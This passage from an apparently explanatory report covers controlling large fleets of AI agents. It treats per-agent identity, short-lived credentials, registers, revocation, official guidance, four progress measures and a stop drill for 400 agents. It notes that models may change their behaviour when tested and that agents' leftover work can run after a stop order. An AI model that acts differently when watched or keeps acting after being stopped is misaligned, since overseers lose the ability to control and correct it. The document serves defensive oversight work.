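| Average number missing from a 99.9% complete register | 0.01 | 0.4 | 30 |

One person can keep track of ten agents. A shared list, a short-lived credential for each agent and a script that kills the processes cover most needs. If something goes wrong, stopping all ten loses little work, so the team doesn't need a way to stop only the affected agents.

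With several hundred agents, software has to register each worker, issue its credential, and remove the registration and credential when the worker stops. It also becomes worth adding a way to stop one worker without stopping the others. Software that computes the grant for each task becomes worth adding too, because no administrator can write 40 grants a minute.

With tens of thousands of agents, even small error rates create constant work. In a fleet of 30,000, a register that is 99.9% complete still misses about 30 agents at any time, so the company needs software that continually finds unregistered agents and cuts them off. It also needs to be able to stop agents in groups, because stopping the whole fleet may cost too much and finding the misbehaving agents one at a time takes too long. In the Hugging Face incident, a responder who wanted to stop only the agents on the message board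 would have needed a record of which evaluation each agent belonged to, and would have needed to search it within seconds.

The agents' access can matter more than their number. Ten agents that can change the payroll need most of the controls that a fleet of several hundred would need, while 30,000 agents that summarise public manuals in a sealed environment may need fewer.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

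The fullest official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives its publication date as May 1. It asks organisations to:

- give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates
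- keep a trusted register, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it
- check identity and permission at a central decision point for each request
- let people interrupt a task while it runs
- widen agents' access and autonomy in phases, and be ready to reduce them again
- prevent agents from writing to the logs.

The six agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many fleets now changing production code go well beyond that limit.

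The guidance suits a new fleet better than a running one, because its phases start with little access and add more. Retrofitting a running fleet means removing excess access that agents already have. In an appendix of prerequisites, the agencies say to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. They want this done before any agent starts, and don't explain how to do it once agents are running.

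NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly asked questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, how an organisation should revoke an agent's keys, and how it can set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. The paper covers agents inside an organisation, including those that write and deploy software, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

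In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles that drew on over 600 formal responses, a figure reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: each agent has an identity traceable to whoever launched it, its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and it can't alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

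A practical guide with worked examples is still to come. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.) Companies can already use NIST's more general guidelines on protecting access tokens, completed on September 15 (NIST, 2026).

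AWS sells many of the products in its five maturity levels, so the levels are partly a sales guide. At level four, services receive the user's identity in a signed token, and agents get extra rights only when needed and lose them automatically. At level five, software continually compares permissions with recorded use, and testers try to impersonate agents and escalate their rights. A company moving off a shared key needs to compare permissions with use at least once much earlier, before it enforces any permissions. None of the levels includes a test of whether running work stops.

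The six agencies, NIST and AWS agree on separate identities for agents, short-lived credentials, minimal permissions and records of what each agent did. They differ more on human approval. The six agencies require it for high-impact actions, while NIST warns that too many requests teach people to click "allow". US officials disagree too. MeriTalk reports that Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wants a person always involved, while Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies have the staff for it.

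Technical details can also conflict. The six agencies want mutual TLS on every call between an agent and a service, which is hard to do with a gateway in between. NIST also mentions DPoP, which avoids that problem.

None of this guidance sets a target for revocation time in large fleets or specifies how the controls should change with the number of agents. The six agencies' "periodically" could mean every year, but even a weekly comparison would miss nearly every worker that runs for ten minutes. AWS says annual reviews are too slow for agents but doesn't suggest an interval. It also recommends a dedicated role for each agent without saying whether 400 copies of one program count as one agent or 400. A company has to settle these points itself before it can tell whether it follows the guidance.

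### Four measures

A company can measure its progress with four figures, all of which it can check against the services' own logs.

| Measure | Calculation | The 400 agents before the migration | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable actions | Actions that lead to exactly one instance, divided by all logged actions | 0% | A false name still counts if nobody verifies it |
| Standing keys | Keys that agents can use and that last longer than a day, with the services each one opens | One key, 12 services | One broad key looks better than 12 narrow ones |
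| Time to last effect | Time of the last effect at any service, minus the time of the stop order | Unknown | Work scheduled for after the test doesn't count |
| Effects through the gate | Effects that the gateway recorded, divided by all effects at the services | 0% | The few effects outside may be the most serious |

Standing keys need the second number because a count of keys doesn't show how much a thief could reach with one of them. If the company replaces its one key with 12 narrow keys, the count rises from one to 12, but a thief who steals one can now reach only one service.

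To check traceability, somebody who didn't build the system can pick 300 entries at random from the services' logs and try to trace each to an instance. If 1% of all actions were untraceable, all 300 attempts would succeed only about 5% of the time, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the true figure is below 1%. The sample may still miss a rare kind of action, so the tester should draw extra entries from the package registry and other sensitive services.

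The company should also record how long it took to move from the first alert to the stop order.

### A stop drill for the 400 agents

The drill's organiser plants several markers beforehand and takes no part in the response. The markers are harmless pending tasks that each add a line to a test file if they run. One is a message that will wait ten minutes in the deployment queue, another is a job scheduled for that night, and others belong to a subworker and to an automatic retry. One worker is told to keep trying despite any errors. The responders don't know where the markers are. The agents' prompts don't mention a drill, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models may change their behaviour during a test.

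The drill then has three parts:

1. **One worker.** The person on duty receives a single line from the test database's log. They have to find the instance, its task and its owner, and stop it while the other 399 keep working.
2. **One program version.** Responders learn that `refactor-worker` 3.2 is faulty. They have to stop every copy, perhaps 100 workers, and prevent the orchestrator from starting more.
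3. **The whole fleet.** Responders have to stop all 400 workers without the company's normal login system, so they need the emergency route.

A fleet that still shares one key will probably fail the first part, but it can practise the third.

The company sets the limits in advance. For the whole fleet, it might require that no service accept a call more than 30 seconds after the order, which allows at most 2,400 calls at the normal pace. It might also require that all 12 services confirm the stop and that no marker run in the next 24 hours. If the night job adds its line to the file, the scheduler didn't check whether the worker's grant was still valid. The markers reveal only the kinds of leftover work that the organiser thought of, so the company should also search the services' logs for other late effects.

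The drill also covers restarting. The orchestrator brings workers back in small groups with new grants, and the organiser tries a few of the old credentials to check that they still fail. Somebody also has to find changes that workers left half finished.

Stopping 400 agents for half an hour loses 200 agent-hours, so a company might run the third part once a quarter. It can run the first part automatically every day on a worker that exists only for the test. It should repeat a drill after any large change to the harness, the gateway or a service, because the change may have opened a route that the previous drill couldn't test.
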